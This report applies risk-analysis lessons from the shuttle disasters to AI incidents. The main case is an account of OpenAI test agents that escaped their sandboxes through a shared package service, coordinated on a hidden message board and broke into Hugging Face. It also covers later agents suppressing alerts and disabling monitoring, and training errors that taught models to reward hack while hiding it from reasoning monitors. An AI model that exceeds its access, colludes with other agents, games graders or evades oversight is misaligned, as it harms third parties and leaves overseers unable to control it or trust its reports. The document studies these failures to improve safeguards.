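|---|---|---|
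| Probability of a weak bond | 0.0059 | 0.00149 |
| Probability that inspectors miss it | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Probability that a tile flies with a weak bond | 0.00295 | 0.0003 |
| Expected number among 20,000 tiles | 59 | 6 |

The gap has grown from fourfold to tenfold because one schedule affects both safeguards. This is the common-cause problem again. The analyst can see how it works here, but not in ASI-PATH, which has no node for a schedule.

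The National Academies' *Appendix B Overall Framework of Probabilistic Risk Analysis* distinguishes two kinds of human error in the model. Some errors are steps in the accident, as when a pilot shuts down the wrong engine. Others, like bad gluing, make a later technical failure more likely. *Human and management factors in probabilistic risk analysis* (Paté-Cornell and Murphy, 1996) drew on studies of the shuttle's heat shield and of the Piper Alpha oil platform, where a fire killed 167 people in 1988.

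### When survival looks like safety

The formula uses fixed probabilities for what people do under a given management, but people can gradually change their minds about which actions are acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described how this happened at NASA before *Challenger*. Hot gas had damaged O-rings on earlier flights. The design permitted no such damage, but the shuttles had returned safely. Engineers and managers came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and each safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. It can happen without anyone knowingly breaking a rule, because the group's idea of what is normal changes.

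*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching *Challenger* in temperatures colder than the rockets' design allowed, but pressure at NASA and its contractor kept the warnings from stopping the launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found a similar pattern with the foam. Foam loss violated the design requirements, but management came to define it as an acceptable part of shuttle missions and a maintenance issue to handle between flights.

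A safe return can persuade people that a risky launch was a sound decision. Suppose two managers each approve a launch with the same known fault. One shuttle returns safely because the debris happens to miss the wing, and the other breaks up. Both managers took the same risk, but colleagues may praise the first for a successful mission, and that manager may approve the next launch more readily. The near-miss research that Barrett and Baum cite suggests that the lesson people draw from a safe return like this depends on whether they see it as a disaster that did not occur or as one that almost did.

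A near miss usually suggests that the risk of disaster is higher than previously thought. Suppose a spacecraft is equally likely to be sturdy or fragile. A sturdy one has a near miss on 5% of flights and a disaster on 0.1%. A fragile one has a near miss on 40% and a disaster on 4%. The chance of disaster on the next flight is 2.05%. If that flight is a near miss, the craft is eight times as likely to be fragile as sturdy, and the chance of disaster on the flight after it rises to about 3.6%. A manager who records only that the craft came back would instead lower the estimate slightly, from 2.05% to 2.01%.

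Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Stan Kaplan that made this kind of update using the shuttle's near misses before *Challenger*. The analysis could have indicated a much higher chance of failure than NASA's figures, which relied partly on its experts' unsupported estimate of 1 in 100,000 for a booster failure.

### Normal accidents and high reliability

The sociologist Charles Perrow was pessimistic about how much good management can achieve in a hazardous system. His normal accident theory, published in 1984, concerns systems whose parts interact in complex ways and affect one another too quickly for anyone to step in. He argued that an unforeseen interaction will eventually cause an accident in such a system, even if everyone follows the rules and every part works.

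Researchers who study high-reliability organisations are more hopeful. They looked for what is common to places such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people run dangerous operations with few accidents. According to Kroll and colleagues' summary of this research, such organisations investigate small irregularities, value maintenance as well as new work, and study failures to improve the system instead of looking for someone to blame. They also spread responsibility for safety widely but make clear who decides, and let duties overlap so that staff can check one another's work.

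The theories disagree most directly about redundancy. High-reliability researchers see a backup as protection against error, while Perrow sees it as another part that can interact with the rest. The shuttle gives some support to Perrow's view. Paté-Cornell and Dillon point out that an additional auxiliary power unit provides a backup but can also leak hydrazine, a fuel that may catch fire or explode. They recommend weighing one risk against the other, which means calculating in each case whether a backup helps.

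Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that the high-reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk systems. The findings are also hard to apply to AI, because a carrier crew can learn from small mistakes over thousands of landings, while a company that trains a new kind of model gets few repetitions, and each model may behave differently from the last. Perrow's theory raises a different problem for the analyst, since the fault tree will omit any accident nobody foresaw and so underestimate the total risk.

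### Whether culture can have a number

Kroll and colleagues argue that the elements of a safety culture are not "deployable artifacts with predictable risk-reduction effects". For example, experiments with assigned devil's advocates have found little effect when colleagues regard the dissent as a formality. An official critic also needs independence, information and some influence over decisions. A risk model that cut the probability of disaster by 20% for every company with a critic would therefore lower the estimate for some companies whose critics had no effect.

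They also distrust multiplying small failure probabilities, especially ones a manufacturer supplies, because the result ignores interactions and poor maintenance. They would probably object to any estimate of ASI catastrophe, since they reject questions about disasters from hypothetical future AI. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents can happen even when no part has failed, and that safety depends on how the whole system controls its parts. Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, partly agree, saying that fault trees and event trees may be too simplistic on their own for catastrophic AI risks, though variations could be very useful. They suggest that companies also try system-theoretic process analysis, a method Leveson developed to examine how safety controls might fail to work as intended.

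Risk analysts reply that they use probabilities because good statistics are missing. In Stanford eCorner's *System Analysis in Risk Assessment* (2010), Paté-Cornell gives this reason for breaking a system into scenarios. Many people at NASA considered such probabilities too subjective, until it became obvious that there was no better alternative for a new system. Managers still have to decide where to spend money, and without an estimate they rely on intuition.

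An analyst can also use the method without putting a number on culture as a whole, for example by estimating how often technicians take a shortcut when they have six hours for a job instead of ten. Paté-Cornell's team built a similar model for anaesthesia, which linked limits on working hours to doctors' fatigue, and fatigue to the risk for patients. To estimate how often accidents happened, the team used anonymous reports from Australian anaesthetists. Among the first 1,000 reports, 80 described a disconnected breathing circuit. Assuming that doctors reported about one such case in ten, the team estimated that disconnections happened in 7.2 of every 10,000 operations.

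The method can also estimate the risk of accidents that have never happened. Paté-Cornell and her students found that rare maintenance errors sometimes made the flaps and slats on one wing of a popular airliner drop in flight. No crash had resulted, apparently because the drop had never happened at a critical moment. They calculated the chance that it would, and the airline changed its maintenance procedure.

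This reply is convincing for actions that people repeat and others can observe. Even rough numbers can then support a comparison. If both failure probabilities in the gluing example were twice as high, the totals would double, but the rushed schedule would still be four times as bad. The reply is much weaker for a single decision by senior managers, such as Johnson's choice to leave its procedures alone, because there is no frequency to measure. AI has the further problem that nobody knows how much a skipped test changes the probability of losing control of an ASI, whereas the airline analysts knew what a dropped flap does to an aircraft.

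Paté-Cornell also recommends studying how warnings travel through an organisation. An analyst would find out who learns of a warning, who can block it, whether it reaches the person who decides, and how long the response takes. The alarm's sensitivity matters too, because people switch off an alarm that sounds too often, and one that sounds too late leaves no time to act. Analysts can collect this kind of evidence before an ASI exists, because AI companies have already had warnings that failed to stop the work, including those before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

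## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: warnings that did not stop the work

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Agents are AI models that work through tasks on a computer by themselves. Nobody at OpenAI had told these agents to attack another company. OpenAI staff had seen signs of the problem in late May, late June and early July, but each time the work carried on or soon resumed. This timeline comes mainly from a technical report OpenAI published on 26 August.

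The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. Each worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer meant to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. But the sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages, and agents used it to leave one another messages and to get online. Most of the activity came from a research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's commercial models. OpenAI had trained the prototype for persistence and teamwork and never planned to release it, so checks done only at launch would not have covered it.

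### Three warnings

The messages began during training. On 12 May an agent whose task depended on a missing file left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board. By 26 May agents had also used the service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and instances of forbidden internet access. OpenAI has not said which team this was or what it did with the information.

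Stopping then might have prevented the most harm, because the models were still learning. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published on the same day as the report, says the training runs began in May and June. The prototype therefore had access to the message board and the internet while it trained.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert about scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board and a way to move through the network. The on-call staff then advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI later found that agents had gained administrator rights over the service the day before the alert and had used them until 4 July.

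The staff on call had noticed the problem and largely understood it, so a better alarm would not have helped. OpenAI hasn't published the reasons for the staff's advice. Those on call may have expected a hacking test to produce hacking, and odd behaviour by agents may also have come to look ordinary, as foam loss did at NASA.

Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents knocked out the package service. Responders found an unauthorised administrator account the next day and took the service offline. Over 5 and 6 July they removed the shared credentials and blocked the route the agents had used, and OpenAI reported the software flaw to the service's maker. Rebuilding the service also unintentionally wiped the agents' message board. The response leaders did not know the board existed or understand how much the agents' communication mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and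 the on-call responders had seen it in June. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July agents were back on the internet and had built a new board.

Paté-Cornell advised tracing who learns of a warning, who can block it, and whether it reaches the person who decides. On 27 June the warning reached people whose advice could have stopped the run, but they advised against stopping it. In July the leaders acted within a day, but on incomplete information. A company could fix one of these failures without fixing the other.

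### From the intrusion to the shutdown

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, counts roughly 1,200 agents on the new board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from a foothold on one server to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

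Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. The next day OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its data. By the time OpenAI noticed its own part, the attack was long over and the FBI knew about it, according to a Reuters account in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

An alert on 19 July finally set off OpenAI's response. It was about agents breaking into OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and on 20 July the two companies realised that they were probably looking at the same attackers. OpenAI made this public the next day. Hugging Face might have traced the attack without help, because its own investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's package service.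 But OpenAI's account gives no reason to think that its alarms would have caught the attack if the agents had not also broken into the company's own systems.

After OpenAI decided to stop, it still had to find everything that was running. Staff began shutting down ExploitGym soon after the alert and blocked it completely on 20 July. By 23 July they reported that all work with the prototype's model family had ended, but on 29 July they found and shut down one more version. The authority to stop work is less useful when nobody has a complete list of what is running, especially if agents can take over a cluster in half a day.

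### Causes in training and testing

OpenAI runs tests of this kind without the filters that keep its public products from helping with hacking, because a filtered model would look weaker than it is. But it also ran these evaluations without its chain-of-thought monitors, which covered many of its large training runs and most of its internal use of coding agents. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning and alerts a person need not change what the model can do, so the usual argument for testing without safeguards doesn't justify leaving out monitoring.

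OpenAI has since tried other safeguards from its products. In preliminary experiments, running the models with the public version's instructions and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. An automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript OpenAI tested.

With those safeguards off, much depended on the agents' own restraint, which often failed. METR found agents that recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought it should not harm real infrastructure without authorisation. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission and continued. Other agents refused to take part, including one that called the activity "clearly unethical".

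Training had rewarded some of the behaviour that OpenAI later saw in July. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It gained access to the hidden original, copied it and received a high score, so training reinforced the copying. OpenAI later reviewed transcripts from a run that contributed to the prototype and found that agents had increasingly probed off-limits infrastructure. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. If staff had tracked these measures in June, they might have noticed the increases. It is hard to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training, though, because designers often want agents to find shortcuts.

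Some training tasks depended on files that agents could not reach, which gave the agents practice at looking for other ways to get access. OpenAI had not intended to set such tasks, but unreliable infrastructure and small configuration errors are hard to eliminate in such large training runs.

ExploitGym had a similar problem. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and the test's creators thought some tasks might be impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board. The agents rarely gave up, and those that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its public products permit.

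OpenAI could have known before July which tasks no model had solved. Removing those tasks would have made it harder for evaluators to detect when a new model can do more than the last one. OpenAI is instead changing its training so that graders reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. According to METR, within hours of setting up the board they had found a way to produce the required answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores.

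The barriers meant to keep agents off the internet and to keep them from contacting one another both depended on the shared package service, and agents got around both through it. A fault tree might have a separate node for each barrier, and an analyst who overlooked this common cause and treated them as independent would multiply two small probabilities and underestimate the chance of both failing. Detection was not fully separate either. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that the agents inside OpenAI's systems could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials from the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool.

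### How much earlier monitoring could have helped

OpenAI estimates that the chain-of-thought monitoring in place by late August would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight. For its review of old transcripts, it improved its monitor's ability to detect the kinds of behaviour the investigation had already uncovered. If the monitors now in use share those improvements, they will perform better on this incident than on an unfamiliar one.

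A day's warning is also only useful if someone acts on it, and the on-call staff of 27 June had two weeks. In the earlier formula, a flaw that has already arisen causes harm with probability 1 − *n* × *t*, where *n* stands for noticing it and *t* for then stopping it in time. The values here are invented:

| | *n* | *t* | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak monitoring, hesitant response | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
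| Better monitoring only | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.72 |
| Better response only | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.15 |

With these numbers, a company that buys an excellent monitor but doesn't change how it responds removes only about a sixth of the risk. Improving both removes more than four-fifths.

More monitoring also produces more false alarms. If one agent run in 10,000 is dangerous, and the monitor flags 95% of dangerous runs and 0.5% of harmless ones, staff will get about 50 false alarms for every real one. The July experiments alone launched tens of thousands of agents, so a company could easily run enough agents for this to happen. People who have dismissed 50 alerts in a row may be quick to dismiss the next. OpenAI did not give a false-alarm rate with its estimate.

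### New rules for escalating and stopping

OpenAI paused some of its training and announced changes to how staff report misbehaviour by models and who decides how to respond. Some of these changes were in force by late August, but much of the response procedure was still in development.

| Weakness in the incident | Change | State in late August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No chain-of-thought monitoring of the evaluations | Compulsory monitoring of reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models use tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | In force |
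| Staff let a run continue after an alert | For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force |
| Leaders did not hear about the message board | Severity levels that determine which behaviour staff must escalate and which teams must respond | In development |
| Evaluations resumed before leaders understood the problem | Clear rules on who may pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart | In development |
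| One version of the model kept running | Tools to find and halt runs by type of agent, workload or test, and to end evaluations if nobody answers a page | In development |

On 27 June the run continued because nobody had decided that it had to stop. Under the new 30-minute rule, doubt is enough reason to stop a run. This should help with the problem Barrett and Baum raise in their near-miss research, because staff no longer have to agree on what an ambiguous incident means before they act.

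The rule might still not have stopped the run of 27 June, because the responders had recognised that the misuse of the package service was real and judged it tolerable. The outcome would have depended on whether OpenAI classed unauthorised communication between agents as severe. The planned severity framework lists such communication, along with attempts to get around boundaries, among the behaviours that may indicate misalignment, but OpenAI had not yet published the level of response each one requires.

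Outsiders will find it harder to judge whether staff use the rule. Pausing delays research, and a responder who halts several harmless runs may come under pressure to be less cautious. OpenAI says that paged responders can end the experiments concerned. An analyst would want to know how often they have done so, and what happened to them when the alert was false.

### Disputes over the account

People outside OpenAI were asking for more detail within days of the disclosure. Fortune (2026) reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, avoided journalists' questions, saying the investigation was continuing, and that the company promised a technical report. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, asked for "radical transparency", according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study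 and to provide $100 million of computing power for cyber defence.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the August report omits the instructions OpenAI gave the agents and is less technical than Hugging Face's own account. The report follows the agents almost hour by hour but contains little about people, and it does not explain why the on-call staff let the run continue or whom the team in May told. METR could not fill this gap because its remit excluded the earlier training incidents and OpenAI's investigation and planned fixes.

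OpenAI's two documents differ on how much blame the company accepts. OpenAI writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but uses "should" in the summary it published the same day. "Should" fits the evidence better, because OpenAI's staff had seen both the message board and the forbidden internet access by the end of May.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, broke its own internal policies and put growth ahead of safety. It also alleges that the company has held back information from investigators. According to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026), the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering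 of publicly available information" and some redacted messages. In Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a company spokesperson replies that the suit appears to single out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and points to the published reports and stronger safeguards. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

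California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events". OpenAI's description is more convincing about the details of the attack, which used several previously unknown security flaws, than about the general pattern. The agents had already set up a message board and reached the internet in May, and they did both again within about a day of the restart on 7 July. Anyone who knew the whole history on 7 July would have had good reason to expect another attempt, even without knowing how it would succeed or whom it would affect.

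Later disclosures also raise doubts about relying on monitors. According to Boone's account of the lawsuit, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Any estimate of how early a monitor would have paged someone depends on the monitor still running. CyberScoop reports that METR has told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to watch the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

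Outside authorities may not hear about such cases in time to help. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European Union's duty to report serious incidents applies once a model is on the market. The prototype that did most of the damage was never on the market, so the duty may not have covered it.

The complaint also says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company has disclosed only 28 of these incidents. The total alone does not give a failure rate, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests it ran or how serious each case was. But the case files could show how often someone saw a warning, how long the decision took and whether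 the run stopped. With enough of these files, an analyst could estimate *n* and *t* from real incidents instead of inventing values.

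## Training mistakes found late: a reversed reward and a misplaced penalty

Researchers notice some training mistakes only after the run is over, whereas OpenAI's staff saw the agents' message board weeks before the attack on Hugging Face and had time to act. In 2019, a wrong sign in OpenAI's code made a language model pursue the opposite of its goal while the researchers slept. Anyone who read a page of its output would have known something was wrong. In a run that Google described in October 2026, a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. This mistake was harder to see because the training removed some of the evidence that would have revealed it.

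### A wrong sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a version of the language model GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way. Paid labellers picked the best of four continuations, and a reward model learned from their choices to score new text. Reinforcement learning then pushed the language model towards high scores. A model that pursues the score alone soon writes nonsense, and one of theirs produced strings like "easily easily easily!" The team therefore subtracted a penalty for straying from ordinary language. For an opening *x* and a continuation *y*, the full reward was

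*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

Here *r* is the score, *π* is the probability the model in training gives the continuation, *ρ* is the probability the original model gave it, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model in training has moved from the original.

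A change to the code then introduced a bug that reversed the reward. Reversing the whole of *R* would by itself usually have produced gibberish, because it also rewards the model for straying from ordinary language. But the same bug also changed the sign of the KL penalty. Judging by the outcome, the two changes cancelled out for the penalty, so the model was trained to produce the lowest-scoring text it could while still writing natural English.

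The paper's formula for the ideal model shows why the text stayed fluent. With the correct reward, the ideal model chooses each continuation with a probability proportional to *ρ* × e^(*r*/*β*). The bug in effect turned this into *ρ* × e^(−*r*/*β*). Some invented numbers:

| Continuation | Original probability *ρ* | *r*/*β* | Correct reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 0.3% |
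| Neutral | 0.499 | 0 | 12% | 2% |
| Sexually explicit | 0.001 | −10 | almost 0 | 97.5% |
| Gibberish | 10⁻¹² | −10 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Gibberish scores as badly as explicit text here, but it stays rare even with the reward reversed because the original model almost never writes it.

Labellers had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low. With the reward reversed, the model quickly learned to write only such text, even when the opening was innocent. Good labelling made the result worse, because the better the reward model predicted what people disliked, the more reliably the language model could produce it.

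The researchers were asleep and discovered the problem only after training had finished. They suggested a version of Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker on an assembly line stop production, so that any labeller could halt a training run. Labellers see the output first, but they could stop a run in time only if they were rating new output while it was under way. They would also have to recognise that the amount of explicit text was abnormal, even though their instructions had led them to expect some.

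The same project had a less obvious failure when the team trained models to summarise. Labellers preferred the model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles, but the model was mostly copying whole sentences. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labellers who mainly checked for copying could work fast. Ziegler and colleagues failed to detect this during training, when the ratings looked excellent. They later found that two researchers agreed on the best of four texts about 60% of the time, while a researcher and a labeller agreed less than half the time. Other drops in labelling quality were often discovered after a run had ended, sometimes long after. The team planned to collect future labels in batches, leaving time to check them before the next round of training.

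### A penalty on written reasoning

A model that cheats on a coding task may first write in its reasoning that it could copy the expected answer into the program. If the grader reads this and lowers the reward, the model can avoid the penalty by not cheating or by not mentioning it. Not mentioning it can earn a higher score, because the cheating is still rewarded. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) uses the accidental penalty as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

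Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the measurements, which come from a small run that was not part of any production model. During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, while solution features associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. After Google stopped showing the grader the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in a comparable run. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less, though it comes from only one pair of runs.

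If the features in the solutions track the number of hacks, the figures imply the following for every 100 hacks at the start:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Hacks it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Hacking would have risen by a quarter, and unmentioned hacking would have quadrupled, but a monitor that caught every hack the model mentioned and no others would have shown a 10% improvement. Counting only suspicious words would have made the run look even better.

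The error therefore damages the evidence that monitoring relies on. If a warehouse docks a crew's pay for every accident in its logbook, the crew will log fewer accidents, and the manager can no longer tell whether fewer are happening. Similarly, a model trained under such a penalty could produce clean reasoning because it behaves well or because it has learned to leave misconduct out of its reasoning. The damage is greatest where the actions look innocent by themselves, because the reasoning is then the main clue. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail in such cases. Companies have other defences. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* describes monitoring as one of several layers, along with safety training, behavioural tests and code review.

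Companies penalised their models' reasoning by accident, even though the danger was public knowledge well before these disclosures. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reported that penalising a model's "bad thoughts" left most of the misbehaviour in place and made the model hide its intent.

### The same error at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic accidentally trained against the chain of thought (CoT) in several of its Claude models, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. One technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward in about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's training episodes, and it also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. A separate error in Opus 4.6 affected less than 0.01% of samples, concentrated near the end of training. The reasoning of the earlier Opus 4 was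 also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not clearly decided whether to avoid this kind of training. A code reviewer could not have caught the Opus 4 problem, because the code broke no agreed rule.

OpenAI found its own case by building a tool to detect such training automatically and applying it to past runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* says that in GPT-5.4 Thinking, these graders scored 1.5% of trajectories (records of a model's attempts at a task).

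| Case | Training affected | How the error came to light | When | What became of the model | Check proposed or added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | A whole run | Researchers noticed it | After the run | The published samples are cheerful, so the team evidently trained again | A stop cord for labellers (proposed) |
| Google, 2026 | A small run | Staff analysed an existing run | After the run | Never part of a product | Graders no longer see the reasoning |
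| Anthropic, smaller error | Under 0.01% of Opus 4.6 samples | Anthropic disclosed it; method unclear | By the time of the model's system card | Released | None that caught the larger error |
| Anthropic, larger error | About 8% of episodes | Anthropic disclosed it; method unclear | After it had affected three models | Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 released | Audits (proposed by outsiders) |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% of trajectories | Automatic scan of old runs | After release | Released | The same scan, for future runs |

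The number of models affected is a more useful measure here than the number of days an error lasted. A sign error that lasts one night ruins one run. Anthropic's larger error affected three models, and noticing the smaller one earlier did not lead the company to find it in time.

It is uncertain how much harm the accidents did. OpenAI compared graders with and without access to the reasoning and found no measurable effect on the rewards. Scores on a test of how easily monitors could read the model also stayed fairly constant. The reviewer at Redwood Research wrote that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern he would otherwise have had about deploying the models. But the comparison could have missed a small effect. Two graders without access to the reasoning might disagree 3% of the time just because their instructions differ slightly, which would hide a 1% effect.

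The reviewer was most worried about rare statements. If a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories and the grader penalizes it each time, that is only 15 trajectories in a million (the review gives ten times as many, apparently a slip). But a frontier run may be large enough for the model to learn from them, and it could then stop mentioning the desire without any change in its overall monitoring score. He put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at about 3%. He also thought that the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action, so early evidence of bad goals is more likely to be lost.

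Preventing these accidents would not make written reasoning fully trustworthy. Training on a model's final answers can also affect how it reasons, and a new model may pick up habits from an older model's outputs. In what they call small follow-up experiments, Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained two models that both learned to reward hack. The one trained with a KL penalty, the same kind of restraint that kept GPT-2 fluent, gave reasoning that did not match its conduct, while the one trained without it reasoned openly. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Kevin Baum, 2026) argues more generally that if breaking a rule still earns more than obeying it after the penalties for getting caught, training can favour reasoning that excuses the violation, even when no grader reads that reasoning.

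### Which checks would have worked

The 2019 bug would have been easy to catch before the run. A reviewer could have scored the same hundred texts with the old and new code and compared the results. A short trial would also have revealed the bug. Ziegler and colleagues already had an artificial version of the task in which a classifier trained on Amazon reviews supplied the reward. With the sign reversed, the text would have become more negative by the classifier's measure. During the run, even a crude alarm for explicit text could have woken someone.

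Those methods need changes to catch a penalty on reasoning. An alarm for a rise in talk of hacking would not have gone off at any point in Google's run, because the talk declined. A better alarm would compare signs of hacking in the solutions with mentions of it in the reasoning, and alert staff when the two diverge. Code reviewers have to check what the grader receives as well as what it does. Redwood Research suspects that many groups at Anthropic were building training tasks in parallel, that any of them could expose the reasoning to the grader, and that nobody was responsible for checking them all.

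It proposes reading 100 random samples of the exact text that goes to the reward model. If a share *p* of the samples has the error, the chance of seeing it at least once in *k* samples is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*:

| Share affected | Chance of finding it in 100 samples | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% | 78% | about 200 |
| 0.01% | 1% | about 30,000 |

This assumes that the reader knows exposed reasoning counts as an error, which isn't safe to assume after the confusion over Opus 4. For rare cases, a program could change only the reasoning in a transcript and check whether the reward changes. Redwood Research guesses that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable process would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. It calls this wild speculation, but even if the work took ten times as long, it would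 be a small effort for a company training a frontier model.

The cases give uneven evidence about these checks. OpenAI's scan has the best support because it found real errors that everyone had missed, though only after the fact. Google's small run shows that a trial can reveal the effect when there is a second run to compare it with. A trial that finds nothing is less reassuring, because rare habits may change only in a much larger run. All but one of OpenAI's experiments on this applied the pressure to more samples than the training of any released OpenAI model had. However, the experiments measured other properties of the reasoning, not the rare admissions that worried the reviewer.

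The evidence for live alarms is weaker. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks while staff built an automatic classifier to monitor them. Staff modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until staff can review them by hand. The company gave up research time to do this, which is some evidence that it takes the problem seriously, but the pause doesn't show how many errors the classifier catches.

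### Time to discovery

For training mistakes, *n*, the probability in the earlier formula that someone notices a flaw, depends on how long the checks run. If they find an error with probability *d* each day, the error survives a run of *T* days with probability (1 − *d*)^*T*. With *d* = 0.1, it survives 30 days about 4% of the time and 60 days about 0.2% of the time. This formula suits an error like the reversed reward, which is equally visible throughout the run, though its *d* is close to 1 whenever somebody reads the output and 0 when everyone is asleep.

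An error becomes harder to catch over time if it also trains the model to hide the evidence. Suppose *d* starts at 0.1 but falls by a tenth each day for this reason. The error then survives 30 days 37% of the time and 60 days 36% of the time, so the extra 30 days add almost no chance of catching it. An analyst who assumed a constant *d* would badly overestimate the safety of a long training run. These numbers are invented, and in Google's run the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its hacks at the end, so real traces may fade more slowly. Checks on what the grader receives avoid the problem because they don't depend on what the model reveals.

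Sometimes developers miss a problem because the test for it does not exist yet. Cheng notes that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has stronger control over its written reasoning than any current model, which makes the reasoning easier to disguise. Nobody knew this when the model came out, because the benchmark that measures it came later.

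## The GPT-4o release of April 2025: testing under a deadline

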